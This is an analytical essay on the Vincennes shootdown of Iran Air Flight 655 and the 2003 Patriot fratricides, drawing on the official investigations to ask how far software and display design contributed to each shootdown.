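# What the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns show about the software safety of autonomous weapons

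## The two weapon systems, the shootdowns and the investigations

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both air defence systems were computerised, and none of the three aircraft posed a threat to them.

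Writers on military automation still cite these events. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, cites the two Patriot shootdowns as evidence of what happens when people lose control of even simple automated systems, and notes that humans were "in the loop" both times. Such accidents have continued. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the accident from the Navy's 152-page investigation.

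### How Aegis and Patriot work

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air defence system. Its SPY-1A radar followed many objects at once, and the ship's Command and Decision computers kept a track for each, a record of its position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. Operators at consoles in the combat information center could select a track and read its figures on a small display, while four large screens showed the captain and his senior officers the overall situation as symbols. In 1988 the large screens could not show altitude in real time.

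These details come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. In an endorsement added to the report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis gave a crew long radar range, fast reactions and a shared picture. He added that nobody had advertised it as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* (1988) described Aegis as a $570-million system "designed to identify and track dozens of targets at once".

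Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps crews identify aircraft. A ship or battery sends a radio interrogation, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. Four IFF modes played a part in the shootdowns.

| Mode | Users | Part in these events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military, unencrypted | All coalition aircraft over Iraq used it in 2003 |
| 2 | Military | The *Vincennes* crew associated one code in this mode, 1100, with Iranian F-14 fighters |
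| 3 | Civil aircraft, and military aircraft as well | Flight 655 answered in this mode, with code 6760, throughout its flight |
| 4 | Military, encrypted | US forces relied on it in 2003 to recognise friendly aircraft |

An encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the other possible results are much less conclusive. Any aircraft can answer in Mode 3, and according to the Fogarty report, Iranian military aircraft used Modes 1, 2 and 3 and at times flew along commercial routes. No reply is also ambiguous, because neither a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder nor an incoming missile would answer.

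The Vincennes's radar detected Flight 655 at 06:47 Greenwich time, when the airliner was 47 nautical miles away and had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's computers opened a track, number 4131 in the later records. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew then had to identify it. They checked its IFF replies and airline timetables and, from 06:49, radioed warnings on the military and international distress frequencies. One man reported a Mode 2 reply, although the computers recorded none from this aircraft, and another tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen.

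At about 06:51 the captain, Will Rogers, told his superior that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. He decided to fire in the last half-minute before 06:54 and turned the firing key, and two missiles left the ship when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The whole sequence took seven minutes, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four of them when he decided. People identified the aircraft and gave the order to fire, using measurements from Aegis.

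Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (2003), a battery has a command station, a radar and launchers, and two operators watch icons for friendly, hostile and unknown objects on a digital map. Its designers in the 1970s meant it to shoot down aircraft, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, wrote that Patriot had no assigned air defence role in Iraq in 2003. Batteries were there to stop tactical (short-range) ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

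Such targets leave a crew very little time. A battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one short-range Iraqi rocket, the FROG-7, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* (2003). Patriot's software therefore takes on target classification, a task that Aegis left to the crew. It compares each track's flight profile and other characteristics, including any lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria, and labels the track as a type of object, such as an aircraft or a missile.

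In semi-automatic mode, the system labels a track and recommends an engagement, but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires on a track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operators work from the label on the screen, and in Iraq the system had many chances to mislabel a track. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Iraq's aircraft never flew. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost by definition any aircraft in the sky was American or British.

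Under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire, permission to fire depended heavily on what the crew believed the object to be. After the mistaken attack on the US frigate *Stark* in May 1987, revised rules allowed American commanders in the Gulf to act on signs of hostile intent without waiting for the first shot. In 2003 the rules allowed a Patriot battery to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. An honest mistake about identity could therefore lead to a shot that complied with the rules, and investigators concluded that this had happened with both the airliner and the Tornado.

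### The shootdowns

Flight 655 was an Airbus A300 on a regular service from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. When it took off, the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about eight nautical miles from the cruiser, while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor. In its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, Iran said the aircraft was in Iranian airspace when it was hit. The cruiser's sensors had measured the airliner's flight accurately, but the crew took it for a fighter.

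The Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile struck it at 23:48 on 22 March 2003, which was already 23 March in Kuwait, so sources give both dates. The Tornado's pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the Patriot system had labelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

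On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Central Command's account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala, some 50 miles south of Baghdad, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* (2003) reported that he was on a bombing run, but Central Command's later investigation found that he was returning to his carrier, the *Kitty Hawk*. Two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). This attack and the one on the Tornado were cases of fratricide, the military term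 for mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces.

### The investigations and the public record

The airliner shootdown is by far the best documented. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, which directed American forces in the region, appointed Fogarty to investigate on the day it happened. Fogarty's team held hearings in Bahrain from 13 to 19 July, and engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Virginia extracted the data from the ship's tapes. The investigators could then compare the crew's memories with the computer data, often second by second.

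Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, and the Pentagon released a 53-page version in August with endorsements by Crist and Crowe. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action, but Crist sent a letter of censure to the officer who had advised Rogers on the air threat. Crowe argued against the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Crist also thought that one false report about the aircraft's flight may have been pivotal to the decision to fire, but Crowe doubted it.

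The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, conducted an inquiry from outside the US military and completed a fact-finding report in November 1988. Its conclusions, published with its safety recommendations as ICAO (1989), include that the airliner's crew held the proper certificates and qualifications for the flight.

The Patriot shootdowns led to more inquiries than the Vincennes shootdown, but the published findings are less detailed. The Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry into the loss of the Tornado had access to the wreckage, the accident data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary in May 2004. It lists eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles and a fault in the Tornado's IFF, but not how much each one mattered.

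Central Command investigated all three Patriot incidents. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) gives the published result for the Tornado in a few sentences. The investigators found no negligence and said the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Nathan White's family waited more than 20 months for the findings on his death. Central Command's summary explained how the two batteries and the command centre strengthened one another's confidence in the mistake but, as The Washington Post noted, not how they first mistook an aircraft for a faster missile.

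The US Army also ran inquiries. The British summary mentions a board of officers and a safety board, and the Army's Inspector General studied Patriot's performance, but the public summaries do not include their findings. An Army command did publish a history of its air defence operations in the war, which raised the possibility that electronic interference contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The U.S. Army (2004) said in a statement that it had already begun to change Patriot's hardware, software and tactics.

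The last investigation was by the Defense Science Board, whose task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard briefings from the Army Inspector General, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. Its full report is secret. The public summary has three pages of findings and recommendations, followed by a list of briefings whose titles give some idea of what the full report may contain. One briefing is an additional assessment of the F/A-18 incident, and another discusses Patriot's battle management and its "software tabs".

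Gaps in this record make the software harder to judge. In the public Fogarty report, censors removed the rules of engagement after two introductory sentences, along with many timeline entries. The heading "Combat Systems Doctrine" has no text beneath it, although the technical team had examined the doctrine the crew had entered into the ship's computers. Engineers also could not extract data from the Aegis display system, so nobody can establish which tracks the captain and his two senior advisers called up at their consoles.

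More basic material is missing for Patriot. Readers can learn that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad, but not which speeds, angles or altitudes defined one. They have no log of what the software displayed and what the operators pressed. The Fogarty report, the British summary and the Defense Science Board summary do not describe any safety analysis of the software from before the shootdowns, so readers cannot tell whether engineers missed these errors or foresaw them and accepted the risk. Full disclosure might not answer everything, since the Defense Science Board had access to secret material and still wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

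The evidence is therefore strongest for the *Vincennes*, where claims can rest on recorded data. Claims about the Tornado rest on a summary by investigators who saw the evidence, and claims about the F/A-18 rest on a good deal of inference. In both wars, Central Command examined the conduct of forces under its own command. This is normal military practice, but it makes the British and civil aviation inquiries more valuable as checks.

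### The question

Whether these were software failures depends partly on what the term covers. Most people use "bug" to mean that a program departs from its specification, but a program can also do exactly what its designers specified in conditions for which the specification was wrong. A search for bugs alone would probably miss most of what the investigators criticised. Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed", and Crowe agreed but still wanted better displays. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's software, displays and operating rules as a poor match to the conditions in Iraq, which is a criticism of the design rather than a report of a malfunction. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for years, attributes the fratricides to both human and machine failures.

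Software safety engineers give each software function a criticality ranking, based on the harm it could cause and the control it has, and require more analysis and testing for the functions that rank highest. In principle, this catches dangerous requirements as well as coding errors. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the problem is instead how armed forces buy and develop software. It says accidents become more likely if developers hear from operators only in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. On that view, more rigour within the same process might have made little difference.

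Software safety practice could have prevented each shootdown only if a software function contributed to the loss and engineers had ranked that function high enough to examine it closely. Their examination would then have had to expose the particular conditions that arose over the Gulf in 1988 or over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003, and someone would have had to act on the findings before the weapon was deployed in war.

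## Vincennes: accurate sensor data and a mistaken crew

The tapes from the *Vincennes* recorded the radar's measurements, the aircraft's IFF replies and most of the operators' button presses. A less heavily censored copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report restores much of the timeline in which Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The testimony differs from the tapes on the aircraft's altitude, speed and IFF code, and Fogarty accepted the tapes as valid.

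### The flight as the ship recorded it

Iran Air Flight 655 was scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas at 06:20 Greenwich time but left at 06:47. The delay mattered because the Vincennes crew used a timetable to recognise airliners, which American ships in the Gulf had first received only five days earlier. The identification supervisor checked it when Flight 655 appeared as a new track. The only departure it could have matched was scheduled for 27 minutes earlier, and the next airliner was not due to leave for more than two hours.

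| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | not given | Fighters taking off; Mode 3 code 6675 (recorded code: 6760) |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Mode 2 code 1100; an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | An F-14 approaching; one officer suggested an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | 360 | Descent between 25 and 20 miles |
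| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | 7,800 feet and 450 knots |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Descending |
| 06:54:22 (launch) | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | 7,800 feet |
| 06:54:43 (impact) | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | 7,000 feet |

The recorded figures show an ordinary climb, but not what kind of aircraft was climbing. Speed was a poor guide, because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and American forces had seen Iranian F-14s patrol at 350 to 400. The radar operators also could not judge a contact's size. This made the aircraft's IFF code, and whether it was climbing or descending, important evidence for identifying it.

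Rogers could give little attention to either. His ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 06:43. At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the consoles. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on the officer beside him for the air picture. At about 06:51 another officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing and told both men it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged him. Crowe found that nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 identification.

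### The military code

The *Vincennes* could interrogate an aircraft's transponder in two ways. Its computers automatically interrogated every track beyond five miles once a minute, in Modes 1, 2 and 3, and stored each reply with its track. An operator could also interrogate by hand and read the reply on a separate device, the remote control indicator. He selected a track and set a range gate, which fixed the distance from which the device accepted replies. The gate did not move with the selected track, so the operator had to move it as the aircraft flew on, or the device would keep accepting replies from the old position.

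According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate, so his device was still set to receive signals from the airfield. That morning a layer of air near the sea surface was acting as a duct, carrying radio signals much farther than usual, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. Iran had at least one F-14, about six F-4 fighters and a C-130 transport there. The supervisor read Mode 2, code 1100, and announced a possible F-14.

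This explanation fits the button record and the weather, but it is an inference, because the computers did not store a Mode 2 reply with the track. Fogarty mentioned another possible source of confusion: the C-130 was sending Mode 1, code 11, which an operator could misread as Mode 2, code 1100. But the C-130 took off only as the Vincennes fired its missiles, so it could explain a report made at 06:50 only if its transponder was already working on the ground. Technicians later found that one of the 16 phase shifters that steer the IFF antenna's beam was dead and another was weak. The recorded data suggested no significant loss of performance, though stray replies from outside the main beam were possible. Fogarty concluded that no maintenance fault had contributed.

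The crew could have caught the error. The small readout at each console listed the IFF modes that the computers had matched to the selected track, and for this aircraft it should have shown only Mode 3. The tactical information coordinator passed track reports over the ship's internal voice circuits. He said that he interrogated the aircraft again after the Mode 2 report and got only a Mode 3 answer, but the F-14 label stayed on the large screen.

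Crowe did not think the false code was critical, because an attacker might send a civil code or none at all. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. His point about Rogers is fair, but the label also affected people who could not see Rogers's displays. Rogers's superior, aboard another ship without a usable live data link, agreed to the engagement partly because the *Vincennes* crew had told him the aircraft was an F-14. By 06:52 the radio warnings were also addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

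### The reports of descent

The second error, reporting that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, came much later. Fogarty judged that the ranges and altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude, and he repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free. According to General Crist, the reports described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile with increasing speed. On the tapes, the airliner climbed about 1,700 feet between 16 and 10 miles away.

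Fogarty offered two simple explanations. The coordinator may have called out ranges alone, which listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his readout. Either mistake is easy to imagine because the figures were similar. At 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet, and the range then fell through 11 and 10 while the altitude rose towards 13,000. Fogarty could not prove either explanation, and Crowe called the error "by far the most puzzling mistake". Crist thought the coordinator could not have been reading his display at all and favoured an explanation based on stress and expectation, which Navy doctors had suggested to the investigators.

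Three other men supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but their memories are poor evidence of what the displays showed. The air control supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The tapes show the airliner at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. The ship's report that evening also gave 7,800 feet, along with a speed of 445 knots. Another operator testified that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, and said of the number, "I haven't been able to get out of my mind".

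Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire. Crist suspected that the last such report was pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because even an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could attack, and one more piece of information would probably not have settled the matter. Rogers's conduct gives Crist's view some support. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and held back, in part because the ship had detected no radar transmissions from the aircraft. The aircraft then came ten miles closer and still did not answer, but the main new evidence of an attack was the supposed dive. The adviser who relayed the report of the dive to Rogers did not check the altitude, which was displayed correctly on the console in front of him.

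### The reused track number

In a later account of the false reports, the ship's computers play a larger part. American and allied ships shared tracks over a data link, and the *Vincennes* first entered the airliner on it as track 4474. The *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles to the east, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the computers on the *Vincennes* adopted that number. At 06:51 the British destroyer *Manchester* joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, as 4474. Fogarty's timeline includes all of this and also shows that an operator on the *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the strike aircraft was flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

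Rogers is the source of the claim that this operator, or another, passed on the wrong aircraft's data. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, sets out his account from a lecture and interviews between 1990 and 1992. Rogers said he had asked what 4474, the airliner's old track number, was doing. Someone typed in that number and read out the figures for a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending at high speed. Neither man knew that the airliner had a new number, because the system did not alert operators when it merged two tracks. If the operator had selected the airliner's symbol on his screen instead, he would have seen its data.

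Dotterway tested the account statistically and concluded that it held up. The airliner's recorded altitudes and ranges fall almost on a straight line, with a correlation of −0.997. Adding the single reading for track 4474 weakens the correlation to −0.293. The drop confirms that the reading belongs to a different aircraft, as Fogarty's timeline already indicated, but it cannot show that anyone reported the reading to Rogers.

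The recalled speeds are better evidence for Rogers. Two members of the crew remembered 445 and 450 knots, much closer to the A-6's 448 than to the airliner's 383. The altitude they remembered, about 7,800 feet, fits less well. The timing is also a problem, because the computers dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator had looked at it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. The stream of descent reports that worried Crist and Crowe began around then. Looking at the wrong aircraft might have started the belief in a descent at 20 miles, but it could not have given the crew new readings in the last half-minute.

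Fogarty wrote that no track "crossover" had occurred. He meant that the link had never given the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. An operator could still have looked up the old number. The number change is documented, but its effect on the decision is unproven. Rogers called it one piece of the puzzle.

### The ship's position and conduct

The *Sides* is the obvious comparison because it had no Aegis system and some of its crew identified the aircraft correctly. One man identified the track as a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular service. He and another witness said he had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. Someone else described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. A further witness decided the track was not a threat, based on past experience and because it would pass far from the *Sides*,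 F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, and there were no radar emissions. However, the *Sides* was under much less pressure, since it was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, became the best-known critic within the Navy. In 1989 he wrote in the naval journal *Proceedings* that the *Vincennes* had behaved aggressively in the Gulf before 3 July and that Iranian forces had not been threatening in the preceding month. Fogarty's account of the morning is more favourable to Rogers. An Iranian boat fired near the cruiser's helicopter at about 06:15, and Rogers asked permission to engage at 06:39. His superior first asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving. Rogers answered that they were approaching and received permission at 06:41. The captain of the *Montgomery* testified that two boats had manoeuvred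 erratically and appeared to approach, and that his own ship had received a report of small-arms fire from the boats.

The cruiser's location became a public controversy in 1992, when John Barry and Roger Charles of Newsweek, in *Sea of Lies*, accused the Navy of concealing that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. Crowe denied a cover-up in testimony to Congress that year. The less censored copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report includes the finding that the ship entered Iran's territorial waters during the fight with the boats, but not the time it entered. At 06:49 and 06:51, the ship's radio operators told the airliner that the warship was "operating in international waters".

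The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into those waters while the threat remained imminent, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied them correctly. Crowe went further and blamed Iran for starting the fight and for letting an airliner take off into it. He also defended sending an Aegis cruiser into such confined waters, because it was the best available protection against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. These replies address whether Rogers was entitled to be there, but not how the ship's position affected his crew's judgement. By 06:54 the chase had brought the ship within a mile of the centreline of Flight 655's airway, so an airliner on its normal route would fly almost straight at the ship, and the crew took that course as a sign of attack.

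The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as evidence that it was hostile, although this evidence was weak. American ships sent nine warnings. Five went out on the military distress frequency, which commercial aircraft would not answer, according to the briefing for arriving ships. The other four went out on the civil distress frequency, the last of them from the *Sides*. They gave a course and speed but did not identify which aircraft they were for. Each ship had only one radio for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour, so the *Vincennes* could not quickly ask air traffic control about the aircraft.

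Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency "significantly negligent", but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to listen, and he criticised the warnings as ambiguous. The civil aviation inquiry concluded that the airliner's crew either were not monitoring the frequency or did not realise the warnings were meant for them. The Navy had reason to know of problems with its warnings to airliners. On 8 June the frigate *Halyburton* had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, and the pilot obeyed, turning into a near miss with another airliner.

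### What "performed as designed" covers

Crowe said that Aegis "performed as designed", and there is strong evidence that the sensors and computers did. The radar's altitudes closely matched those sent by the airliner's transponder, and witnesses on the *Sides* confirmed that the airliner was climbing. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the computer data alone.

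Aegis did not identify the airliner as a fighter. Crowe said it was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and this is consistent with the less censored text, which describes some of the rules entered in the ship's computers. One rule automatically labelled unknown tracks as "assumed enemy", but only above 55,000 feet and at speeds of at least 1,150 knots. Flight 655 never came near those values. A person labelled it hostile, following a regional directive to mark every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crist later ordered his staff to correct that directive.

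One finding seems inconsistent with the verdict of excellent performance. Another rule was supposed to alert operators to any inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. The airliner flew through that range, but Fogarty found that no target had triggered an alert. He did not explain why, though the rule may have had other conditions that the available text omits.

Although the system performed as designed, Fogarty doubted that the design suited the Gulf. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that in the Gulf its weapons could often react more quickly than its sensors could evaluate a target. He therefore considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, but the large screens in front of Rogers could not show it in real time.

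The range gate is the clearer design fault. An operator who forgot to move it for a minute and a half could select one aircraft and read another's code. Designers can expect that kind of lapse in a control room during a battle. Fogarty also asked the Navy to review how it trained IFF operators, which suggests he was not sure they knew how the device worked. That weakens the usual defence of the design, which is that trained operators did know. A device that can attach a hostile code to the wrong aircraft in this way is not safe for deciding whom to shoot at, even if every circuit works.

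The altitude display is a harder case because its design made the crew's error more likely and harder to notice, even though its data were correct. Every operator who had selected the track could see its altitude, and comparing two readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. But the crew had to work out the trend themselves and report it by voice, over a circuit so overloaded that they had to switch to another during the fight.

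Other details suggest that the displays were too hard to use in a hurry. The large screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, drawn slightly off its true centre. Rogers knew the airway was wide, but he thought airliners kept to its centreline, and he treated a deviation of three or four miles as suspicious. In the last minute the officer at the air warfare console, who had not finished qualifying for that post, repeatedly pressed buttons that produced only a prompt to select a weapon. Even with better displays, Rogers would have faced the facts that Crowe considered decisive: an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying towards him in the middle of a fight and not answering.

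Both admirals nevertheless asked for changes. Fogarty recommended that the Navy:

- reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude;
- find the best way to make the range gate follow the selected track;
- find out why the internal voice circuit had degraded under load.

He also wanted missile exercises to include drones flying like airliners, with the matching IFF codes. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. After he and Defense Secretary Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up, Crowe also recommended more "human engineering" of the displays. He wrote that the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the captain and his main assistants should not have to look back and forth between screens to find it.

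## Target classification: how Patriot took a Tornado for a missile

In Kuwait in March 2003, Patriot's software classified a Tornado as a missile, and the crew acted on that classification. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the radar mismeasured the aircraft. The error arose when the software classified the track. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew misidentified an aircraft that the computers had measured correctly.

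### From measurements to a label

In simplified terms, the Ministry of Defence summary says that Patriot classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flew like one and returned no friendly identification.

A missile and an aircraft with a dead transponder both send no reply, so Patriot has to tell them apart mainly by flight profile. This works only if the stored criteria for missiles are narrow enough to exclude aircraft.

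The Army's values are secret, but an invented example shows how criteria can become too wide. Suppose one missile dives gently at 250 to 400 metres per second and another dives steeply at 800 to 1,000. To catch both, a rule with one range for speed and one for angle has to accept any speed from 250 to 1,000 metres per second at any angle from gentle to steep. It will also accept a slow, steep dive, which neither missile makes but a fighter returning to base might. Each missile that designers add can widen the ranges further. Patriot's real rules may be more elaborate, but the same problem applies to them.

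Hawley, who studied Patriot during its development, called its engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He thought classification mistakes were especially likely in the lower airspace where Patriot operates, because it is cluttered with aircraft.

### The descent of ZG710

Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that the unit may have failed to interrogate the aircraft or to notice that it did not answer. The RAF Board found no firm evidence that the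 Tornado, ZG710, answered any interrogation during its mission.

After finishing their task over Iraq, the two men re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, ran their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot then began to descend towards Ali Al Salem from 23,000 feet (The Times, *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*, 2004). McCarthy describes the manoeuvre as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until shortly before the approach and then dives rapidly towards the runway. Such a dive can look like an attack to a radar near the flight path.

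The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a track marked as an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading directly towards them. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. The system interrogated the track and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired when the aircraft was some 25 kilometres away. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, only about 5,000 feet below where it had begun its descent.

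### What the RAF Board blamed

The criteria for anti-radiation missiles matter most for judging the software, out of the eight contributory factors the Board listed. They were "very broad" because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. The Board thought they "should have been much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". In its summary, the Board does not describe that threat or claim that tauter criteria would definitely have excluded this aircraft.

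The course of the war supports the Board. According to The Times, nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems. This appears to be true of Iraq, though an American F-16 fired a missile near Najaf that AP identified as an AGM-88. The US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, counts 408 AGM-88s among the munitions that coalition aircraft used. It puts Iraq's combat aircraft at about 325 before the war but rates the overall capability of Iraqi aviation as low. Planners could not have known that those aircraft would stay on the ground, but they had reason to think an Iraqi anti-radiation missile unlikely.

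Flight International (2004) reported that the ministry described the circumstances as "unique", but a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". Both may be right, because many aircraft could have flown a profile that matched the criteria, but few would have done so with a silent transponder while heading for a battery with poor communications.

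The Board was more definite about the transponder, concluding that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement. A power supply failure most likely explained the missing reply, and investigators learned that the cockpit might not display some failures of that kind. The Board ruled out external damage and found that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, deliberately or by accident. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended checking IFF with every aircraft after take-off and installing a cockpit warning that would work in every failure mode.

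The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war generally, not just on the Tornado. It said many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and it remained puzzled why nobody had found the resolve and money for a robust fix. The board did not publish a failure rate, but the people who set Patriot's criteria should still have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer.

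The battery could in principle also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode, but its crew had not loaded the codes. The Board considered that this had made the accident more likely. Mode 1 could have identified this aircraft as friendly if the power failure affected only the encrypted part of its transponder, but not if it disabled the whole transponder. It is unclear from the summary which happened. McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a double-check on Mode 4, but it could have worked as one here only if the transponder could still reply in Mode 1.

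Information from outside the battery would have been a better safeguard because it did not depend on the transponder. The Board listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that its computer chose to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the data link that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. McCarthy doubts that the voice relay could have helped once the symbol appeared, because messages took too long to go back and forth.

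The Board also judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a Patriot crew from firing on a friendly aircraft labelled as an anti-radiation missile. It criticised the doctrine of reacting quickly and engaging early, and training that covered generic threats but not Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Tornado followed the published heights and speeds for its return, but planners had set these without considering the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado crew had to know about the failure to use them, and the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

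The Board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The label was provisional, based on one stretch of flight. A few more measurements could have distinguished the Tornado from a missile, because an aircraft levels out before it lands, while a missile aimed at a radar keeps coming. The Board did not publish how long the crew would have had to wait. The crew could not have known that the label would change, and the same delay could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. The finding therefore reflects worse on the system, which presented a provisional label as grounds for immediate fire, than on the people who believed it.

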